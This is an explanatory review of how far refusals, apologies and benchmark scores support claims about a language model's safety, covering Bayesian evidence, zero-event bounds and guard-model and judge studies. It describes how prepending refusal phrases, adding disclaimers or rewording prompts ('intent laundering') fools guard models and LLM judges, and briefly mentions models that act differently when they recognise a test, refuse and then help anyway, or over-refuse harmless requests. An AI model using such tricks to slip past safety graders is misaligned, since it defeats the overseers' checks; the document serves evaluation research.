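# Inferring safety properties of AI systems from surface behavioural cues

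## Cues, dispositions and the weight of evidence

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests. The public sees the results of this training mostly as text, including refusals, apologies, warnings, remarks about ethics, and the model's claims to be careful or honest. People use that text to judge how the system will behave in other situations. How well the text supports those judgements is a question about evidence, and most of the tools for answering it come from older fields. Psychologists have long inferred traits from questionnaire answers, and doctors have had to judge rare dangers from short trials.

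Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent at home. The chatbot replies only, "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", and an observer concludes that it is safe.

### What the observer might mean by "safe"

The observer might be claiming that the reply itself gives no help with making a nerve agent. The observer can check this by reading the whole reply. The opening sentence isn't enough, since a model can apologise and then supply the recipe anyway.

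One refusal is weak evidence for the broader claim that a model declines whenever people ask for help with chemical weapons. Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. The answer may also change if someone asks in Portuguese or has a character in a story ask the question. Supporting the claim therefore requires many requests, worded in many ways, with several replies to each.

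The largest claim is that the system avoids causing harm across situations, including ones nobody has tested. Some of those situations contain no harmful request. For example, a model doing routine office work might come across a password it isn't authorised to use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, identify two assumptions behind such broad inferences. The first is that a model's answers to written descriptions of situations match what it does when other software gives it tools and a memory. The second is that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. Both might hold for a given model, but each needs its own evidence, and many refusals in a chat window provide little evidence for either.

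The smaller claims are legitimate. A moderator deciding whether to let one message through needs only the claim about the reply. But it is a mistake to collect evidence about the reply and then present it as a finding about the system.

### Cues and dispositions

A cue is a feature of a system's visible output that an observer takes as a sign of something they cannot see. Researchers have studied refusal the most. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, even if harmful content follows. Safety-sounding language is a wider category that covers apologies, warnings, ethical remarks and claims of caution, regardless of what the reply provides or what the system does.

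Automated systems may also rely on surface cues. Companies often screen a chatbot's prompts or replies with a guard model, a classifier that labels them harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) added stock refusals, including the sentence quoted above, to the front of replies that guard models had labelled harmful. All seven guard models tested then changed some of their verdicts to harmless. Researchers also use LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's output. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, takes its scores from two such judges, which rate each reply on a five-point scale (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*). Judges make it practical to grade thousands of replies, but anything that misleads them also distorts the scores.

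The inference ends in a claim about a disposition, meaning what a system tends to do across a stated range of situations. Many papers call this a "propensity". The usual contrast is with capability. In the philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites, a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) more simply contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but decline every time it is asked.

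A chatbot's reply can be harmless because the model lacks the knowledge to help with something dangerous or because it declines to help. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, a weak model that knows no chemistry and a strong model that knows the chemistry but declines will score the same on outcomes. But the weak model stays harmless only until someone trains it on more chemistry, while the strong model stays harmless only as long as it keeps declining. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists confusing capability with propensity among the common faults of existing propensity tests, since those tests vary in difficulty and a failure may reflect either one.

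They also object to reporting a tendency as one overall rate, because the rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests that come as direct questions and 60% of those that come inside a story. A test with equal numbers of each would give a refusal rate of 79.5%, while a test with nine direct questions for every story would give about 95%. The model is the same in both tests, so the claim that it "refuses harmful requests" means little without a stated range of situations.

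A disposition can be too strong as well as too weak. In the standard statistical models of test-taking, a person's chance of success rises with ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead model success as likely when a disposition lies within a range that suits the task, and less likely on either side of it. A very reckless system and an overly cautious one both choose badly among gambles. The same is true of refusal. A model that refuses everything will refuse to help make a nerve agent, but it will also refuse a pharmacist who asks about safe doses. Refusing harmless requests in this way is called over-refusal. A refusal from a model that refuses nearly everything is therefore poor evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

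There is some evidence that dispositions like this are stable enough to be worth inferring. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards more or less of four tendencies, such as risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. They then estimated each tendency from the models' choices, and the estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it. However, the researchers had induced the tendencies themselves and had made the main tests easy so that ability would not affect the results. The result supports the idea that a tendency can be measured across tasks more strongly than the idea that an apology in a chat reveals one.

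### When a score measures the thing it names

An observer never sees a disposition directly. *Just aware enough* (2026) makes the same point about awareness in artificial systems, where evaluation gives structured evidence from which people may infer an internal state, but no direct access to that state. Researchers usually turn such evidence into a score, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model refused. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is said to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a personality questionnaire. If it has construct validity as a measure of extraversion, people who score high on it also behave in an outgoing way outside the test.

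That example relies on correlation. Two quantities correlate when knowing one helps predict the other, as when models that apologise more also tend to do less harm. Correlation alone does not show whether one causes the other or a third factor causes both.

In *The Concept of Validity*, a paper on psychological testing, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the score. Correlation between the two is not enough. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury rise.

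Apologies might predict harmlessness without being caused by it. Suppose that developers who spend heavily on safety also happen to prefer a polite house style. Across their models, apologies and harmlessness go together, so a count of apologies predicts harmlessness fairly well. Then a careless developer copies the house style, and its models apologise as often as anyone's but are as dangerous as before. Because harmlessness never caused the apologies, the count was never a valid measure by the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, even while it predicted well.

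A cue's ability to predict a safety property seems to be enough for a narrow purpose, such as sorting next month's models from the same developers when their training hasn't changed. It is much less convincing as support for the claim about the system, because that claim extends to untested situations, where the correlation between cue and property may break. An observer who doesn't know what produces the cue can't tell when that will happen.

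The existence condition is easy to overlook because "tendency to refuse harmful requests" sounds like a single attribute. A model might have one tendency to refuse questions about weapons and a separate one to refuse requests to harass somebody. Stewart and colleagues regard refusal as a strong candidate for a real attribute because an identifiable training process produces it, but they still treat its unity as something to test. If the tendencies are separate, their average doesn't measure a real attribute, and a high score on weapons questions is little evidence of how the model will respond to requests to harass somebody.

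### How far one cue should move belief

A cue can be weak evidence of a disposition even when the disposition causes it. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the cue if the system has the disposition divided by its probability if the system lacks it. To update, the observer multiplies the prior odds that the system has the disposition by this ratio.

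Suppose that 80 out of 100 chatbots are safe in the sense of the claim about the system, and 20 are not. The prior odds of safety are 4 to 1, and a chatbot drawn at random has an 80% probability of being safe. If 95% of the safe chatbots and 80% of the unsafe ones refuse the nerve agent request, then 76 safe and 16 unsafe chatbots refuse. The probability that a chatbot is safe, given that it refused, is therefore 76 out of 92, or about 83%. The refusal raises the probability only slightly because the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, which means safe chatbots are only about 1.2 times as likely to refuse as unsafe ones.

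If only 10% of the unsafe chatbots refuse, they contribute 2 refusals instead of 16, the ratio is 9.5, and the probability of safety after a refusal is 76 in 78, about 97%. The reply is word for word the same in both cases. The probability changes only because unsafe chatbots refuse less often, which the observer cannot learn from the reply.

| Unsafe chatbots that refuse | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Probability of safety after a refusal | Probability of safety if the chatbot complies |
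|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 83% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 97% | 18% |

The last column shows that failing a test can be much more informative than passing it. When most unsafe chatbots refuse, a refusal is almost no evidence of safety, but a failure to refuse lowers the probability of safety from 80% to 50%.

Stewart and colleagues found that models on the HELM Safety leaderboard had a mean pass rate between 0.92 and 0.94 on three sets of harmful prompts, with almost every model passing almost every item. If 93% of all model-and-prompt pairs end in a pass, then a single pass can multiply the probability of safety by at most 1 divided by 0.93, whatever "safe" means and however the safe models are distributed in the pool. It could raise an initial probability of 80% to at most 86%. A cue that nearly every model shows is therefore weak evidence of safety, however reassuring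 it seems. Several such cues together could provide stronger evidence, provided that they don't all have the same source.

Refusal is a common cue because developers train for it directly, and they can do so without doing anything else about safety. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would also refuse when tested, but only because it recognised the test.

The percentages for the unsafe chatbots above are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. If it succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure leaves the odds unchanged. Red-teaming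 reports commonly give a success rate against the model under test, but Kaur argues that readers cannot weigh a failed attack without knowing how the same attack does against a known dangerous model and an acceptable one.

### What a clean record rules out

Instead of stopping at one refusal, a more patient observer might send the chatbot hundreds of harmful requests and get no harmful reply. Doctors met the same problem with operations that had so far caused no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported complication rates of zero that the upper limit on the true rate is still above zero. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

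If the true rate of harmful replies is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that probability is 5%, since a clean record would be even less likely at any higher rate. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to the rule's 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the number of clean trials needed to put the upper limit below a given rate: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

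Kaur gives the example of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If none of a model's 520 replies is harmful, the upper limit on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or one in 174, which isn't small for a service that answers millions of people. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would give no harmful replies to the 520 prompts 59% of the time.

As with a single refusal, how much the spotless record should change an observer's belief depends on the alternatives being compared. If the model's harm rate is either 1% or half that, 520 clean replies multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by nearly 14, and an observer who began at 4 to 1 in its favour ends up above 98% confident. If the rate is either 0.1% or half that, the same replies multiply the odds by only 1.3, and the observer ends up at 84%, about the same as after the nearly useless refusal. Kaur uses this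 to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. The argument is good for common harms, but for rare and catastrophic harms the same reasoning counts against relying on benchmarks. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than a needless delay would need about 900 clean trials to favour half the rate over a harm rate of 1%, and about 92,000 to do so for a rate of one in ten thousand.

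Clean records are even weaker evidence about capability. Testers can show that a model is able to give a harmful answer by eliciting one reproducibly, but no feasible number of refusals shows that it is unable to.

The 3/n figure is also easy to misuse as an estimate. After 30 clean trials the limit is 10%, but this does not show that the chatbot does harm one time in ten. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical article, warns that such limits can backfire when people trying to be cautious use them in later calculations, and it recommends stating any prior knowledge openly. For the chatbot, that would include how similar models have behaved.

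The trials must also be independent. Test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest. Kaur gives the usual correction, which is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between replies within it. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit roughly doubles. The correction is approximate, but treating such prompts as independent certainly makes the upper limit too low.

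Anthropic's published account of Claude 2 shows how the share of prompts that cause trouble can be confused with the share of replies that are troublesome. Testers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and the company reported that on four prompts the model gave a reply worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this supports a range of about 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of troublesome prompts. The share of troublesome replies, which is what users see, can't be calculated from the figures.

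A count of zero also depends on how the counting was done. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, tells readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. For a chatbot, a guard model or an LLM judge usually does the search. If the judge takes an opening apology as proof of harmlessness, the count may be zero because the judge missed harmful responses that began with an apology.

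The most important limit is that the bound holds only for situations drawn from the same source as the test. Kaur shows that without some further assumption it implies nothing about any other source, because the harm could lie entirely in cases that are very rare in the test but common in real use. Kaur also measured text similarity and found that prompts from two well-known benchmarks scored about 0.18 against each other but under 0.06 against some 9,000 real user queries. This gap shows that the link between test and use has to be argued for. It doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from the real attacks they were designed to resemble, because the user queries were ordinary ones. Ten thousand more refusals of the same sort would tighten the bound for that type of request, but they wouldn't show what the chatbot does with a password it finds while sorting someone's email.

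## Changing the wording while the content stays the same

Suppose a chatbot gives a working recipe for a nerve agent, and a guard model labels the reply harmful. A researcher then adds "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" before the recipe and resubmits the reply. The recipe is unchanged, so the correct label is still harmful. If the guard model now labels the reply harmless, that label is wrong, probably because of the apology.

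Several research groups have tested whether wording alone changes the verdicts of guard models and LLM judges. They take replies already known to be harmful or harmless, add wording that leaves the content intact, and compare the verdicts before and after.

### Why the edit needs a comparison

A grader's ordinary verdicts don't show whether it relies on apologies. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of a test set in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A grader that agrees with human raters on that set may be recognising only the apologies.

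Finding a pattern in a grader's training data doesn't show that the grader relies on it either. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. The researchers then had another model edit such patterns out of the sentences without changing how the sentences related. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data.

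Adding any sentence to a reply makes it longer and alters how it reads, which may be enough to change a borderline verdict. Researchers therefore also add control phrases, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and count how many verdicts change. They attribute to the refusal only the changes beyond that number.

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran their judges repeatedly on identical inputs, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its votes. They attribute this partly to how servers group requests. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, treat such random errors as a problem of reliability and consistent errors in one direction as a problem of validity. Averaging several runs reduces random errors but not a consistent preference for apologies.

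### Refusals added to harmful replies

*When Refusal Looks Safe* applies this design to nine guard models from six families. One of its two main test sets contains 282 harmful replies. The researchers added each of three refusals separately to every reply: "I cannot fulfill your request", the same sentence with an apology, and a friendly greeting that ends in a refusal. The three controls were the sentence about Paris, "Here is the information you requested", and "This topic involves safety considerations", which sounds cautious but is not a refusal.

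Their measure is the detection failure rate (DFR). A harmful reply counts as a failure if the guard labelled the original harmful and at least one of the three refusals turned that verdict into harmless. The rate is the number of failures divided by the number of harmful replies:

DFR = (1/N) × Σ max(F₁(x), F₂(x), F₃(x))

Here N is the number of harmful replies, and the sum runs over every such reply x. Fᵢ(x) is 1 if refusal i changes the guard's verdict on x from harmful to harmless, and 0 otherwise. The control rate uses the same formula with the three control phrases.

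N includes harmful replies that the guard missed from the start, and those can't count as failures. A guard that labelled everything harmless would therefore have a perfect rate of zero. The rate can only be interpreted alongside the share of harmful replies that the guard flags before any editing.

| Guard model | Harmful replies flagged, unedited | Failures with refusals at the start | Failures with controls at the start |
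|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

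WildGuard-7B did worst by a wide margin. It flagged only 67.4% of the harmful replies originally, so a failure rate of 37.7% means it changed its verdict on 56% of those it had flagged. The refusal with the apology was enough on its own to produce all of these changes. The controls changed the verdict on only two replies, so extra length and a new opening explain almost none of the effect.

For the larger LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard models, the gap between refusals and controls is about two percentage points, or six replies. The safety-sounding control changed Qwen3Guard-8B's verdict on eleven replies, compared with one for the plain "I cannot fulfill your request". These counts are small, but they are a reason not to assume that every guard has WildGuard's weakness.

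A refusal phrase can cause failures even at the end of a reply. On the second test set, LlamaGuard3-1B had a failure rate of 8.1% when the refusal came at the start and 39.1% when it came at the end. A grader that checked only for stock openings would miss refusals at the end.

### How training data create the shortcut

WildGuard was trained on the WildGuardMix dataset, which contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. Most of the others (8,341) are labelled harmful. A guard could therefore ignore the content, label every refusal harmless and everything else harmful, and still be right 89% of the time. Training rewards correct labels however the guard arrives at them, so it does little to teach the guard to check what else a refusal contains.

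The pattern follows from how *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected replies. It sent each prompt to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply, had GPT-4 label the results, and re-sorted replies that didn't match the intended type. Most of the resulting replies therefore either clearly refuse or clearly comply. Real replies can do both, but the guard's training data included no harmful example that did.

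The same researchers had noticed that an early version of their classifier mislabelled compliant replies that contained caveats and warnings, so they added more such replies to the training data. This may be why a sentence about "safety considerations" hardly affected WildGuard. It is only a guess, because most of the added replies answered harmless prompts and were meant to improve refusal detection.

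GuardReasoner's training data have almost the same gap. Only 114 of their 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. The two Nemotron guards, whose failure rates were close to their control rates, were trained on a different dataset, Aegis2.0, or on data derived from it. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) added 5,200 replies from a model instructed to avoid harmful requests in various ways. Some replies refuse outright, while others offer different help, explain the consequences or change the subject.

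These refusals still count as safe in Aegis2.0, so a guard doesn't learn from the dataset that a harmful reply can contain a refusal. But the safe replies are more varied, so a guard can't find them all by looking for a stock phrase and presumably has to use more of the content. The comparison is consistent with the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in size and in the rest of their training. A stronger test would be to train the same guard twice, once with harmful replies that contain refusals and once without them.

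### Fuller refusals and a repair

The researchers also tested parts of the refusals separately on WildGuard. "Fulfill your request" changed no verdicts. "I cannot" produced failures on 4.6% of the harmful replies, "I cannot fulfill" on 10.0%, and the complete sentence on 21.4%. "I apologize" alone produced failures on 7.1%, and the complete sentence with the apology on 37.7%. *When Refusal Looks Safe* attributes these differences to how completely each phrase expresses a refusal, with more complete refusals affecting the guard more.

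Familiarity may matter as well. The study's main refusals came from the most frequent refusals in WildGuard's training data, so a longer piece is also closer to a sentence that appeared often in that data. Completeness can't be the whole explanation, because another phrase from the same study, "I cannot provide information or guidance on this topic", is just as complete a refusal but produced failures on only 7.1% of the replies. For GuardReasoner-1B, that phrase was the most effective of the six full refusals tried.

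Some of the guards also label whether a reply is a refusal. If a guard labelled the edited reply harmless because it classified the reply as a refusal, both labels should have changed together. This happened in 62% of WildGuard's changes to harmless, but only 19% of Qwen3Guard-8B's. The phrase often made a guard label a reply harmless while still classifying it as complying with the request.

To repair the guards, the researchers searched each one for internal components that carried the shortcut. They used up to 300 cases in which a refusal had changed a verdict, and 150 ordinary examples whose verdicts they wanted to preserve. They then switched off these components, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, without retraining the guard. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, slightly below the 4.2% average for control phrases in the same guards before the repair.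 WildGuard's rate fell to 2.9%, but GuardReasoner-1B's was still 11.7%.

The repair also worked on a third dataset and on refusals in the middle and at the end of replies, positions the search had not used. Guards that report refusals still recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%. This suggests that most of these guards could already detect the harmful content, but that the shortcut had overridden this ability.

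Part of the gain seems to come simply from some repaired guards labelling more replies harmful in general. LlamaGuard3-1B's published scores imply that about 70% of its harmful verdicts were correct before the repair and about 56% afterwards. A guard that leans towards "harmful" will keep that verdict more often when the wording changes, whether or not it still relies on refusals.

### Apologies and tone in front of LLM judges

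General-purpose language models used as judges have no training set that anyone can audit in the same way, so the evidence about them comes only from editing the text they judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested eleven judges that compare two replies and say which is safer or whether they are equally safe. The "apology" they used in the test was also a refusal: "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this."

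In one test, AI judges compared a reply with a copy that began with an apology. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net score of 97 on a scale where 100 means the copy always wins and 0 means no preference. GPT-4o scored 83. Cohere's Command R preferred the original and scored −49, while the larger Command R Plus scored close to zero.

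A more realistic test used replies from two different chatbots. The researchers added the apology to all of one chatbot's replies and measured how much its win rate changed under each judge. The largest change was 15 percentage points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the change was more than two points for nine of the eleven judges.

The results differ so much because even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison when the replies are otherwise nearly identical. When the replies differ in content, the same preference matters only in close cases. The figure of 97 therefore shows how consistently the judge preferred the apology, and the figure of 15 is a better guide to how much that preference distorts a comparison between chatbots.

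Some other surface features mattered less than many people expect. When a model reworded replies to make them longer without changing their meaning, no judge's results moved by more than about two points in the realistic test. Fake citations lowered a chatbot's share of wins by up to eight points, although safe replies about misinformation often cite sources. Swapping the order of the two replies had an effect of up to 29 points, which was larger than the apology's. A panel of three judges with opposing biases was steadier than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts.

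In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied judges that grade one reply at a time. They collected 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals, and wrote nine pieces of text to put before or after them. Six were meant to make a harmful reply sound safe, and three to make a refusal sound dangerous. Eight judges graded the results, including one that only matches keywords and two that use the same model, GPT-4o-mini, with different grading instructions. For each judge, they counted the verdicts that changed from correct to wrong. They also had the same text graded three times to see how often a judge's verdict varied.

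Most judges barely moved. The table gives results for harmful replies and five of the judges.

| Text added to a harmful reply | GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal, then "hypothetically" | 19.9% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Claim that the material is for a university course | 1.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
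| Reflection on the ethics of the request | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Repeat disagreement, for comparison | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The serious weaknesses are specific to particular pairs of judge and phrase. GPT-4o-mini with general instructions changed 58 of its 291 correct verdicts (19.9%) after the short refusal, but the university course hardly affected it. Llama Guard 4 was more affected by the course. Grading each edited reply three times and taking the majority verdict lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate only to 18.2%, so chance explains little of it. DeepSeek's judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of unedited replies, a larger share than any phrase changed, so its results can't show whether the phrases had an effect.

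A refusal arguably changes what a message claims, not just its style, so Zhou and colleagues separated phrases that add a claim from those that add only tone, such as disclaimers and moral remarks. Tone alone changed 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini with general instructions, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. Some remarks improved detection. When a moralising ending was added, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful replies that it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before.

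Human reviewers checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the original label was wrong. The short refusal was combined with a hypothetical framing, so the 19.9% may not be due to the refusal alone. Another limit is that most of the general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized models.

### Why the effects differ in size

Some of the variation comes from how the percentages were calculated. WildGuard's 37.7% is a share of all harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini's 19.9% is a share of those it had judged correctly. Calculated as a share of the harmful replies it had judged correctly, WildGuard's figure is 56%, so the gap between the two graders is wider than in the published numbers.

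The judge's instructions account for much of the rest. With general instructions, the short refusal had an effect of 19.9% on GPT-4o-mini, even though those instructions included a warning that a reply which refuses and then supplies the details is unsafe. With shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, the effect fell to 1.7%. Anyone who uses an LLM judge can easily make that change.

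The effect also depends on the kind of harm. After the short refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 46% of its correct verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of 17 on malware. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) likewise found judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on bad advice in fields like finance. Surface wording plausibly has the most influence where the content itself is hard to judge.

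Rewriting the body of a reply in another style can also change a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 replies as bullet points, news reports or stories, and human annotators confirmed that the harmfulness labels still held. The HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful replies when they were written as stories, up from 12% originally, while LlamaGuard3-8B missed no more than before. Bullet points made the judges slightly more accurate overall. The set had only 50 harmful replies, so each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points.

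### The author of the reply

In all the phrase-insertion experiments, the researcher, not the chatbot, wrote the added sentence. The results therefore show how a grader responds to a cue such as an apology, but not whether chatbots that apologise are more cautious than those that don't. Testing that would require comparing the apologies that more and less cautious chatbots produce themselves.

The edited replies also deliberately break the usual link between refusing and being harmless. More than 99% of the refusals in GuardReasoner's training data are labelled harmless, so a guard that treats refusals as harmless will usually be right about a chatbot that either refuses cleanly or complies. Its errors in real use depend on how often a chatbot refuses and then helps anyway. Such replies also occur without editing. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*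 (2025) describes rewriting the instructions for its refusal judge because the judge counted partial refusals, and refusals followed by information on the harmful topic, as full refusals.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot with that habit, as is any benchmark score from the same grader. Kaur's upper limit of 0.57% after 520 clean replies assumes that the grader missed nothing. If all the chatbot's harmful replies opened with an apology and the grader flagged only 30% of them, roughly WildGuard's rate after the edit, the same 520 harmless verdicts would be compatible with a harmful-reply rate of up to 1.9%.

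## What refusal scores on benchmarks measure

A figure such as "this model refused 96% of harmful requests" depends on how researchers choose prompts, collect replies, label each reply and average the labels. Labelling requires a rule for what counts as a refusal, even if apologies in the replies never mislead the grader. Any of these steps can make the percentage a poor measure of what people mean by safety.

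### Prompts that sound dangerous

Many of the harmful requests used in safety research come from AdvBench, the set of 520 prompts in Kaur's calculations, and HarmBench, a set of 400. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that both sets depend on language that sounds alarming by itself, such as "steal confidential information" or "without getting caught". People who mean harm rarely describe their plans so openly. A model could do well on such prompts by refusing anything that sounds criminal, even if it cannot recognise a harmful aim.

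When ten models received reworded prompts that kept the harmful aim but dropped the alarming language, the average share of prompts that got a harmful and usable answer rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench. A high refusal rate on the original prompts is therefore weak evidence that models will refuse the same requests in calmer words. The experiment can't show that the words alone made the difference, because the rewording changed more than vocabulary. *SciIntBench* (2026), which asks models to help with improper research practices, similarly found that models refused less often as the requests became less overt.

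Many AdvBench prompts are also near-copies of each other. Golchin and Wetter compared AdvBench with an equally large sample of school mathematics questions. At the same similarity threshold, about 11% of the AdvBench prompts had no close match in their set, compared with about 94% of the mathematics questions. Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts is therefore necessary in practice for AdvBench.

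### What produces the reply

A chatbot's refusals can come from parts of the service other than the model, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers often put before a conversation. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put 250 harmless questions to Meta's Llama 2. It fully refused 38% of them with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it.

Some services also block requests with a filter. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on biology prompts, including 15 that openly asked for help with something dangerous. They collected five replies to each prompt. Anthropic's four models got a perfect refusal score on those 15 prompts, but every refusal came from the service's content filter. The score shows that the service blocks such prompts, but not what the models would do without the filter.

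### Deciding what counts as a refusal

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three usual ways to label refusals: a search for stock phrases, a trained classifier and an LLM judge. Searching for phrases takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it makes mistakes. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, the reply began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", so the search counted it as a refusal.

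Phrase matching can also miss a large share of refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. When the list marked a reply as a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. A judge trained for the task agreed with the human labels on 90% of replies, about as often as the two human annotators agreed with each other.

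The error in measured refusal rates varies between models, so researchers can't correct it by a fixed amount. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured refusals of harmless prompts with a phrase list and with a guard model. The guard model usually gave the lower rate for fine-tuned models. For a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions and rarely uses stock refusals, the phrase list gave 0.4% and the guard model gave 3.2%.

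Even a better detector needs a definition of refusal. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent and the chatbot, without declining, explains how hospitals treat people exposed to one, a phrase search would count this safe redirection as compliance. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) would count it as a refusal, because it classifies replies by whether they give substantive help with the harmful request. By the same rule, a disclaimer followed by instructions counts as compliance. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) points out that labelling replies only as "refuse" or "comply" hides cases in which a model answers but changes the framing of the request.

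In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) label a reply by what it delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or agree to help and then don't. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, which complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. Their LLM judge matched the human label for compliance on 95 of 100 test replies, but only 83% of the time on whether a reply that withheld the requested help had supplied a real alternative. The judge in *SomaliBench Eval* declined to grade 34 of 800 replies, which a native speaker then labelled by hand.

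Some replies are useless without being refusals. A model may return nothing, change the subject or produce gibberish. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels unclear replies "ambiguous" and calculates two rates:

Harmful compliance = replies that comply with harmful prompts ÷ all harmful prompts

Over-refusal = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ all harmless prompts

Ambiguous replies count in the denominators but not the numerators, so a model that answered everything with gibberish would score 0% on both measures, which looks perfect. The formulas work well enough when ambiguous replies are rare, but readers need a separate count to know whether they are.

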